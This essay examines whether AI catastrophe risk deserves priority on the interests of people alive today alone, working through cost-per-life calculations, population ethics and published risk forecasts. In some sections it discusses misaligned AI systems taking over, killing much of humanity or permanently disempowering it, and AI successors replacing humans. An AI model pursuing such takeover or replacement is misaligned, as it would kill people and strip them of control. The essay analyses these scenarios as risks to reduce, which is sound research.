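# The case for prioritizing AI risk without relying on longtermism

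## What the argument claims and where it came from

The best-known argument for giving AI catastrophe a high priority is about future people. If humanity survives, they could far outnumber the people alive now. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even slightly reducing its probability is worth a great deal. Philosophers have reasoned this way about extinction for decades. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* cites versions from 1978 onward, including those of Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.

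The present-generation case does not rely on those future lives. About 8 billion people are alive today, an AI catastrophe could kill most or all of them, and money spent now could make that less likely. Preventing their deaths is reason enough to act, whatever one thinks about the unborn. Gilson (2026) reports two ways that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks such a catastrophe could happen. Someone could use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, such as an engineered virus, or AI itself could be like a superintelligent alien that wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

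In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley see two problems with using the longtermist argument to guide democratic governments. First, many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, a government that built policy on that premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. An argument based on the interests of living people avoids both problems. It justifies only limited spending, because there are only so many living people and they will pay only so much for their own safety.

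### Terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example. A global catastrophe is an event that kills billions of people, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths.

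Alexandrie and Eden's *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* takes up Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only people alive now count, nearly all the harm comes from the first 99% of deaths. Parfit argued that most of it comes from the last 1% if future generations also count, as they do for longtermists, because those deaths prevent everyone who would have come later from existing.

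Some people exclude future generations on principle because they hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On this view, creating happy people adds no value in itself, though killing them still harms them. The present-generation case fits this view but does not depend on it. Someone who also cares about future generations can treat its conclusion as a minimum for how much priority AI risk deserves.

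### The calculation

The whole argument fits on one line:

benefit = cut in probability × people killed × value of each loss

Someone using the formula then weighs the benefit against its cost and compares the result with what the same money could do elsewhere.

In an invented example, a program costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people from 10% to 9.9%. That is a cut of 0.1 percentage points, or 1% in relative terms. The expected number of lives saved is 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million, at $1,250 each. Someone who read "1%" as a full percentage point would get 80 million lives at $125 each, so it matters a good deal whether an author means a relative change or percentage points.

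The last term, the value of each loss, can be measured in several ways. Governments mostly use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $40 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would pay $4 million in total to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $4 million. Economists estimate the VSL mostly from the price of extra safety in jobs and consumer products, as Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. Health economists more often count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health.

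The argument also uses a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less, and a timeline, an estimate of when AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist. The timeline matters more here than in the longtermist argument because if the danger is fifty years off, many people now alive will die of other causes first.

### Three conclusions that need different evidence

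People who make the present-generation case do not all draw the same conclusion from it. At least three are in circulation:

(a) Society should spend more on reducing AI risk than it does now.

(b) The spending passes a government's cost-benefit test.

(c) AI risk is the best use of the next dollar that someone wants to give away to do good.

Each needs stronger inputs than the one before. (a) requires only that some available measure costs less than the safety it provides is worth to everyone it protects, without specifying an amount. (b) requires a particular program with an estimated cost and effect, though the government may count only its own citizens. (c) requires the program to be a better use of the money than every alternative, including the cheapest known ways of saving lives. This comparison concerns the marginal dollar, the next one spent, which usually achieves less than the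 average dollar spent so far.

If the $10 billion cut the probability by only 1 in 50,000, far less than in the first example, it would save an expected 160,000 lives worldwide, at $62,500 each. About 6,500 of those lives would be American. *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an interview with the co-author of the paper above, says US agencies will spend up to $4 million to save one citizen. At that rate, saving the American lives alone would be worth $26 billion, well above the $10 billion cost, so the program passes the test in (b). It fails (c) by a wide margin. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, estimates that charities of the kind recommended by the evaluator GiveWell could save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. The AI program would cost nearly fifteen times as much per life.

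So a sound argument for (b) can leave (c) wide open.

### From asteroids to AI

The method predates most of the worry about AI. In 1997 Gerrard and Barber calculated that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $32 billion a year on defense against asteroids, even if humanity had only one more generation to live. The judge and law professor Richard Posner extended the approach in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), applying cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would not become a real threat without decades of scientific advance.

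*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, explains Posner's calculation. He divided the world's annual spending on a risk by the loss if the event occurred, to get the yearly probability implied by that spending. For an asteroid two kilometers across, he assumed 1.5 billion deaths, valued at $2 million each, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. Spending was about $4 million a year, which made sense only if the yearly chance of impact was around 1 in 800 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that spending was too low.

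That result counted only present deaths. For an impact that would end humanity, Posner doubled the 6 billion deaths to account for future lives and estimated a loss of $600 trillion. This is lower than his figure for the smaller asteroid because he valued each life at only $50,000 when the yearly probability was below one in a million. Parson found this adjustment unpersuasive.

Parson's more general complaint applies to any shortcut of this kind. Posner's ratio includes the size of the loss but omits the formula's first factor, which is how much additional spending would lower the probability. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the event.

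Jason Matheny's 2007 article on human extinction estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. Alexandrie and Eden count it among the analyses driven by the argument from future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) later set those generations aside. Lewis knew of no earlier attempt to estimate cost-effectiveness on a person-affecting view, and put the cost at about $9,200 per year of life saved, which is good value but probably not the best available.

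Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* names the present as one of five moral foundations for caring about existential risks, alongside the future, the past, civilizational virtues and cosmic significance, according to *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. In his October 2021 interview, Shulman again applied the argument to government budgets, without appealing to the value of the long-term future. Shulman and Thornley later developed it for the citizens of one country, starting from an estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade. They name Posner as a precedent.

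### The posts of 2022

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. By 2022 its funders were increasingly calling their work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war "longtermist", and several writers thought this was a mistake. Their posts combine a claim about how to introduce AI risk to a newcomer with a claim about what to prioritize, though evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

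Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, wrote mainly about how to introduce effective altruism (EA) to newcomers. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), he argued that two premises are enough: at least a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime, and at least a 0.1% chance that a biological disaster does. He thought these premises already sound strange to newcomers, and that each extra premise about future generations risks losing them.

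Nanda also made a claim about priorities. He is skeptical of the moral theories behind longtermism and has some sympathy for person-affecting views, but he saw basically no important consequences of this for his own choice of work. This claim has weaker support. A 1% chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 80 million expected deaths. This measures the size of the problem, not how much of it a year's work or a million dollars would remove. Nanda's own caveats allow that someone could accept the argument and still reasonably think global poverty, factory farming or climate change is a bigger problem. When a commenter under *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* objected that the pitch left out much of the case for putting these risks first, he called the criticism fair and replied that most people who write such pitches are already longtermists.

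The blogger Scott Alexander made the point about introductions more bluntly two months later. He wrote that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI (AI whose goals do not match human ones) might kill you and everyone you know, and that people can care about this without having a view about the year 30,000. Talking about existential risk also directs objections to the question that most needs settling, whether the danger is real. The newsletter Future Matters read him as criticizing longtermism's brand, not necessarily its philosophy.

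Alexander claimed that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about priorities in practice. He constructed an exception in which one option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain and the other has a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million deaths averted, so a short-termist might be indifferent while a longtermist would choose to prevent the war. He argued that real choices almost never look like this, and that he had made the first option certain so that the two would be equal in value. For charitable donations, he calculated that spending $30 million on saving lives directly does as much good as a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of apocalypse, and he thought the same money could probably cut that risk by much more. That last estimate is a guess, and the agreement he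 describes depends on it.

In July a 23-year-old man in Britain, posting under a pseudonym, applied the argument to his own risk of death. He combined a published forecast of when AI of roughly human ability would arrive with a published estimate of a 7.9% chance that its arrival would lead to existential catastrophe, and compared the result with British mortality tables. He estimated that over the next 30 years he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes. By these figures, if he died in that period, the chance that AI would be the cause was 3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%.

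A commenter pointed out that this sort of statistic exaggerates the importance of any cause of death that affects the young. It would make buses look more worrying than Alzheimer's disease, which should not change anyone's priorities. The author largely agreed and said he had meant the statistic to be vivid. He also doubted that his numbers made AI safety the top cause on a person-affecting view, since they left out cost-effectiveness. But he expected AI safety to rank first for anyone who gave the long-term future even two to ten times the weight of the present. Someone replying on the same forum in August went further, arguing that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people after all.

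The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* makes the case for longtermism, replied in a comment on Alexander's post. He agreed with conclusion (a), that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. On how to introduce people to the topic, he cited message testing in which the educated public reacted about equally well to "longtermism" and "existential risk". A later post, *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist* (2024), sided with Alexander, arguing that most people barely care about possibilities even 20 years away.

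MacAskill's main worry was that any agreement on priorities between longtermists and everyone else was fragile, and could break as the evidence changed or more money came in. He gave the example of people who care only about the present generation. They might judge the risk from advanced AI to be small compared with what they stand to gain, and want to speed up its development.

### The economists

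Economists began studying that trade-off in 2023. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones weighs faster growth against existential risk and asks when a society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. Higher incomes alone justify little risk for people who are strongly averse to it. If AI also greatly reduces mortality, the same people may accept much more risk, because both the gains and the losses are then in years of life.

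In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he models, with no value placed on future generations. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* introduces an extension of his model and similarly concludes that society invests far too little, even on "selfish" assumptions. Both address what a whole society should spend, so a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets still has to compare how much good an additional dollar would do in each.

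## Choosing whose lives and which losses to count

Anyone using the formula must first decide whom to count under "people killed" and what to count under "loss". For a danger decades away, the first decision alone can change the answer fourfold.

### Whose deaths count

The person-affecting idea that creating happy people adds no value is hard to state consistently, as Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, a survey of the philosophy of population. Suppose adding a person always leaves the world as good as it was. Then adding someone with a well-being of 5 results in a world as good as the original, and so does adding the same person with a well-being of 100. The two resulting worlds must then be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

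Some philosophers try to save the idea by restricting whose well-being matters. Presentists count only people alive now, while necessitarians count only people who will exist whatever we decide. Many people use a looser rule without naming it, counting everyone alive when the catastrophe happens.

In a hypothetical case, an AI catastrophe 60 years from now would kill all 10 billion people then living, of whom 2.5 billion are alive today and 7.5 billion are not yet born. A $10 billion program started now would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The program would also change who is born, because it would move people between jobs and cities, and some of them would meet different partners. Of the 7.5 billion not yet born, 5 billion would exist with or without the program, while the identities of the other 2.5 billion would depend on it.

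| Who counts | Deaths counted | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5 billion | 2.5 million | $4,000 |
| People who will exist either way | 7.5 billion | 7.5 million | $1,333 |
| Everyone alive at the time | 10 billion | 10 million | $1,000 |

The necessitarian figure is the least certain. A child conceived a month later is a different child, so over 60 years a large program could change the identity of nearly everyone born. A strict necessitarian would then arrive at a figure close to the presentist's 2.5 billion. On Lewis's more generous reading, planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer still harms the people it kills, and an extinction 100 years away counts as a harm to everyone alive at that point, though not to the descendants they would have had.

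Necessitarianism also has a structural problem, which Greaves illustrates with a choice among three options. Suppose a girl will be born in 2050 whether or not the program goes ahead, so her death counts. Then someone proposes a third option, a much larger program under which her parents never meet. Because she would not exist under that option, her death stops counting, even in the comparison between the original two and even if nobody intends to choose the third.

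Counting everyone alive at the time avoids both difficulties but has an odd result. If we count deaths but not the value of the lives that came before them, a falling birth rate reduces the expected loss, just as a safety measure would.

### The trouble with presentism

A presentist's priorities change as people are born and die. In the example, someone deciding today pays $4,000 for each life that counts. Someone deciding just before the catastrophe, with the same budget and the same cut in probability, pays $1,000, because all 10 billion people are alive by then. If a rival program saves lives at $2,000 each, today's presentist rejects the AI program but can predict that later presentists will wish someone had funded it, even though the danger hasn't changed. Lewis concludes that such views imply a fairly short time horizon and are especially sensitive to near-term risks.

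Greaves gives a starker case, in which two futures have equally many people, none of whom is alive yet. Everyone lives in bliss in one future and in hell in the other. A presentist has to call the two equally good. Greaves finds that presentism has few, if any, serious defenders among philosophers.

The sentiment behind it is common outside philosophy, though. *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter* describes a skeptic who objected that children going hungry today matter, not hypothetical future people. An everyday counterexample seemed to change his mind.

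One defense of the presentist count is that concern often follows attachment, and attachments change. Parents, for example, love a particular child only once that child exists. This is true, but expectant parents also make the house safe before the birth, which a strict presentist sees no reason to do.

A better defense of the person-affecting view is to claim less for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which also considers all possible future generations, and he uses only the first. In the discussion under the paper, he says he would not endorse that stance all things considered. He treats it as one component of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" where several theories have votes, and thinks it is worth working out what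 each component implies separately.

The presentist count is also still a minimum for anyone who gives some weight to people not yet born, provided the program does not harm them in some other way. The three counts differ much less for a catastrophe ten years away, when most of today's population will still be alive, so the choice among them matters little for someone who expects dangerous AI soon. Someone who expects it in 2086 should say which count they are using, because the choice then matters a great deal.

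### Death and other losses

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord gives examples of how humanity could lose its potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. So it is a mistake to calculate expected deaths by multiplying the probability of existential catastrophe by 8 billion.

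The young man in Britain who calculated in 2022 that he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI over 30 years started from an estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe and assumed that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. If it killed only half of the people alive, his chance of dying from AI would fall to about 1.9%, and AI's share of his total risk of death from 41% to 26%.

Besides death, the main loss to count is permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines this as people losing meaningful influence over where civilization goes, with no realistic way to regain it, even if they remain numerous and materially prosperous. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over control does not qualify. Permanent disempowerment might come about through gradual institutional change, without any disaster. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that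 a group of humans could also use AI to seize power and disempower everyone else.

How much this matters to the total depends on how many people would survive a takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. An AI with total power and no interest in people would probably kill them as a side effect of expanding its industry. But keeping them alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for their survival might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, while a commenter could not put it above 10–15%. Even if the AI had this preference, the takeover itself might kill a great many people.

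In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he thinks people would fight rather than wait passively for the oceans to boil, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. By his numbers, about 89% of people would die if AI took over.

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%. Greenblatt's estimate then implies 400 million expected deaths and 400 million expected survivors living under AI rule. Someone who judges permanent disempowerment a quarter as bad as death would add 100 million, bringing the total to the equivalent of 500 million deaths. If a tenth of those survivors instead suffered something twice as bad as death, such as inescapable servitude, the total would rise to 570 million. Levin's estimate implies 712 million expected deaths and only 88 million survivors, so counting disempowerment at the same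 rate adds just 22 million. The weight given to disempowerment therefore matters most to people who expect many survivors.

The weights are hard to defend. Someone who cares only about how pleasant life is might give disempowerment a weight of zero, since the survivors could be rich and healthy, while someone who values self-government might put it well above a quarter. Permanence also matters less here than in a longtermist argument, because a presentist counts the loss of control only for as long as people now alive would have lived. Outcomes worse than death can add a lot to the total even at a small probability if they are bad enough, which makes them easy to abuse in an argument. The safest course is to give the total for deaths alone first and then show what each addition contributes.

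### Ord's other grounds for concern

Ord offers five foundations for caring about existential risk, including the future, which he says moves him most. He calls the reasons rooted in the present the most obvious. A catastrophe would cut short the lives of everyone alive when it struck, and they would see the downfall of everything they had cared about. Counting everyone alive at that time is the third of the counts above, not the presentist one.

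The argument from the past starts with Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Ord says we could not make even a crude iron shovel without what earlier generations handed down. We cannot repay the dead, the argument goes, so we owe it to them to pass the inheritance on. If we did not, we would be the first of some 10,000 generations to fail to do so.

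The argument from civilizational virtue treats humanity as a single agent with a character. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is something like an adolescent, powerful enough to get into serious trouble. Planning only two elections ahead, or about eight years, is like a teenager planning only for the rest of the day. Ord argues that this is impatient and imprudent.

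Lastly, Earth may be the only place in the universe with intelligent life. If so, losing humanity would mean losing something that exists nowhere else. *Ethics of existential risk*, summarizing this argument from cosmic significance, says humanity may also be the universe's only chance to understand itself.

A present-generation case can include all of the argument from the present and part of the argument from virtue, since it is imprudent to neglect a serious danger to your own life whether or not you will have descendants. But Ord's adolescent is imprudent mostly because of the 800,000 years still to come, and that part of the argument depends on future generations. Someone who rejects longtermism can accept the duty to the dead, because it does not depend on future people being numerous or happy. But it does require heirs to receive the inheritance, and failing in it is not a loss to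 people alive today. Cosmic significance is about what the universe would lack, so a present-generation case cannot include it.

None of the last three is quantified. They can add to someone's reasons for wanting the risk reduced, but as *Ethics of existential risk* warns, a view can support reducing it without making it a priority, particularly if other problems are easier to solve.

### If AI systems carry civilization on

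Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks the distinctive loss in an AI takeover may fall on people who are already alive. Bostrom had argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because space could eventually support more than 10²³ human lives. Barnett accepts this argument for an asteroid, which might leave nobody to settle space. But AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably go on existing, and they could build a civilization and expand into space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but there would still be a long future, inhabited by AIs instead of humans.

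If he is right, the astronomical numbers drop out and the present-generation case is most of what remains.

The most common reply, which Scott Alexander makes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, is that the successors might have no experiences at all. He argues that consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable information processing or only with a small subset of it, and that if it disappeared from the universe, the loss might be total. He also doubts whether AI successors would clearly be distinct individuals. Barnett answers that the objection about consciousness assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. Nobody has settled that question, and Barnett's argument needs more than a possibility that the successors would be conscious. If there is a substantial chance that they would not be, most of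 the 10²³ lives are still at stake.

The successors might also be conscious and pursue worthless ends. Ord would count digital beings as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could fulfill its potential, but not successors of very little value. David Denkenberger, commenting on Barnett's post, argued that with so much at stake, the long-term difference cancels out only if a future run by AI differs in value from one run by humans by less than one part in a billion. Most people think it would be worth less, some think more, and hardly anyone has grounds for thinking it would be worth the same.

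Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, which would make the difference brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger answered that this argument holds only if humans are certain to lose control eventually. Even a 1% chance of keeping control for good would be worth 1% of 10²³ lives, which is more than 100 billion times the number of people alive today. Denkenberger has the stronger argument, at least for someone willing to multiply tiny chances by enormous numbers. Barnett isn't willing to do that, because he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years.

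Other commenters questioned whether there would be a successor civilization at all. AI minds might exist only in short episodes, each ending with its task. Or someone might use AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. The power plants would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Like the asteroid, that scenario would leave no successor, so Barnett's argument does not cover it.

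Some people reject replacing humans, however well the successors would live. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for a future in which our actual descendants spread through space, even if AI would produce more objective value. *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many moral views, including some person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing humans against their will and replacing them with much better-off beings. Presentism has the unexpected advantage of avoiding this implication, as do narrow forms of necessitarianism, because these views give no weight to the replacements' happiness.

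The present-generation case does not depend on what AI successors would be worth, because the deaths of 8 billion people are the same loss either way. But Barnett reaches the conclusion MacAskill worried about, that AI development should go faster, largely because AI-driven medicine could save lives among those same people.

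## Estimating the chance of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive

A program can at most eliminate a risk, so the size of the risk limits the benefit the formula can yield. If the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 0.1%, eliminating it saves 8 million expected lives. If the chance is 10%, reducing it by only a hundredth, to 9.9%, saves as many.

The calculation requires an estimate of the chance that AI will kill people alive today, and roughly when. Hardly anyone publishes this. Most published estimates cover extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either over a century or with no end date, so anyone using them has to convert them first.

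### Published estimates

Shulman and Thornley cite two older figures. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk before 2070 above 10%. Each figure is one person's judgment from before ChatGPT, and both are now mostly of historical interest.

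*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in the fall of 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A second group of 655 answered the same question for the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

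A third group of 661 considered only extinction or disempowerment caused by an inability to control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10%, even though AI causing extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than AI causing extinction in any way. The groups were separate, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a difference like this suggests that people aren't firmly committed to these numbers.

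In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants earned rewards for persuasive explanations of their forecasts as well as for accuracy. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the highest median forecast of extinction caused by AI in any group was 4.75%, among general experts on existential risk.

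The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Both groups counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, so a takeover that left many people alive in a growing economy would not count.

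The newest figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the survey of May and June 2026, the most useful one here because it is about deaths. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

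The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares those expert medians with four leading AI models' answers to a similar question. The models' median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, which is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously. But a benchmark can only score forecasts once the answers are known, which isn't yet possible for 2100.

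| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
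| Shendruk, on the 2022 tournament | Experts on existential risk | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 4.75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2050 / 2100 | 2% / 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Four AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | By 2050 / 2100 | 6% / 12.3% |

Several of the estimates are 5%, but they cover different events, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first row would include an AI that permanently ruled over a living population but exclude a disaster that killed a billion people before humanity recovered, while the fifth row would do the opposite.

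Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. Neither group was a random sample, since the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about AI risk and only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

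Wording can also cause subtler errors. One early LEAP question asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. It corrected this after readers objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

The LEAP figures are the best starting point for the present-generation case because they specify deaths and give several dates, which makes them easier than the others to convert into a risk within current lifetimes. They are still opinions, so the calculation should also use much lower and much higher values.

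### From a century to one person

To turn a risk per century into a risk per decade, people usually assume that every decade is equally dangerous. If the risk per century is R and the risk per decade is r, humanity has to get through ten decades in a row, so

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 1 − R.

Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over the century. If the risk is the same in each decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in any one decade is the tenth root of 0.83, or about 0.9815, so the risk per decade is about 1.85%. Dividing 17% by ten gives 1.7%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the total risk rises.

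A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and the world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so one person's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 of the 1.85% chance of catastrophe, or 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of something else during the decade, some before any catastrophe, which lowers the average American's risk to roughly 1%.

For AI alone, Ord's estimate of 10% per century is equivalent to 1.05% per decade. One person's risk of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade is then 0.58% if 5 billion out of 9 billion people die, or 1.05% if everyone does. These figures assume that every existential catastrophe from AI kills billions of people. If Greenblatt is right that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive, the risk is roughly half the second figure.

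### Where the constant rate fails

It is reasonable to assume a constant rate for asteroids, which are about as likely to hit the Earth this decade as in any other, but the danger from AI depends on a technology that does not fully exist yet. The risk may be close to zero until AI systems are capable enough, then rise steeply, and fall again if people learn to control them. Shulman and Thornley accept that the critical period for AI might be more than a decade away, though they expect better preparation to offset some of the later risk.

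It makes more sense to do what Ord did, which was to estimate the chance that the technology arrives by a given date and multiply it by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. For the chance of arrival, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts from April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). To meet its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

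The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance does not pass 50% until about 2057.

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and, as Ord assumed, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, the risk by 2039 is 20% × 20% = 4%. Spreading his 10% risk estimate evenly over a century gives only 1.4% by then.

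The panel's own answers imply a lower danger. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100, divided by an 80% chance of AGI, gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed. Multiplying that by the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 gives 2.5%, close to the 2% the experts stated directly. The two surveys are reasonably consistent, although they asked about different things.

The experts' overall forecast is close to a constant yearly risk. Spreading a 5% risk evenly from mid-2026 to 2100 puts about 0.3 percentage points before the end of 2030 and 1.7 before the end of 2050, and the experts' medians for those dates are 0.3% and 2%. But the forecasts differ widely between two scenarios that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about separately. In the first, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median risk is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the second, AI by 2030 matches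 or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, and the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. The yearly risk in the second scenario is more than twice as high before the end of 2030 as it is after 2050. Someone who expects rapid progress but uses the overall forecast will therefore underestimate the risk and place too much of it in later years.

### How many of today's people would still be alive

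Timing matters most if we count only people now alive, and a rough model can show how much. The model divides 8 billion people into age groups in roughly today's proportions and holds death rates constant at levels that give a life expectancy at birth of about 74.

| Age now | People (billions) | Alive in 10 years | Alive in 30 years | Alive in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1.30 | 99% | 97% | 81% |
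| 10–19 | 1.30 | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| 20–29 | 1.20 | 99% | 93% | 35% |
| 30–39 | 1.20 | 98% | 84% | 8% |
| 40–49 | 1.00 | 96% | 67% | 0% |
| 50–59 | 0.85 | 90% | 38% | 0% |
| 60–69 | 0.65 | 78% | 9% | 0% |
| 70–79 | 0.35 | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 and over | 0.15 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| **All, in billions** | **8.0** | **7.4** | **5.7** | **2.4** |

After 60 years, nearly four-fifths of the 2.4 billion survivors are people who are now under 20.

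The later a catastrophe happens, the fewer years of life people now alive would have left to lose. If everyone died today, the model's estimate of the loss is about 362 billion years of life, or 45 years per person. The estimate falls to 285 billion years for a catastrophe in ten years, 154 billion in thirty years, and 32 billion in sixty years, or about 13 years for each person now alive who is still living then.

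These figures start higher than those of Lewis, who in 2018 subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 remaining years per person, or 247 billion in total. He called this calculation very naive. The model uses a somewhat younger and longer-lived population, but part of the gap comes from Lewis's subtraction, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood. A person who has reached 38 can expect to live well beyond 70.5.

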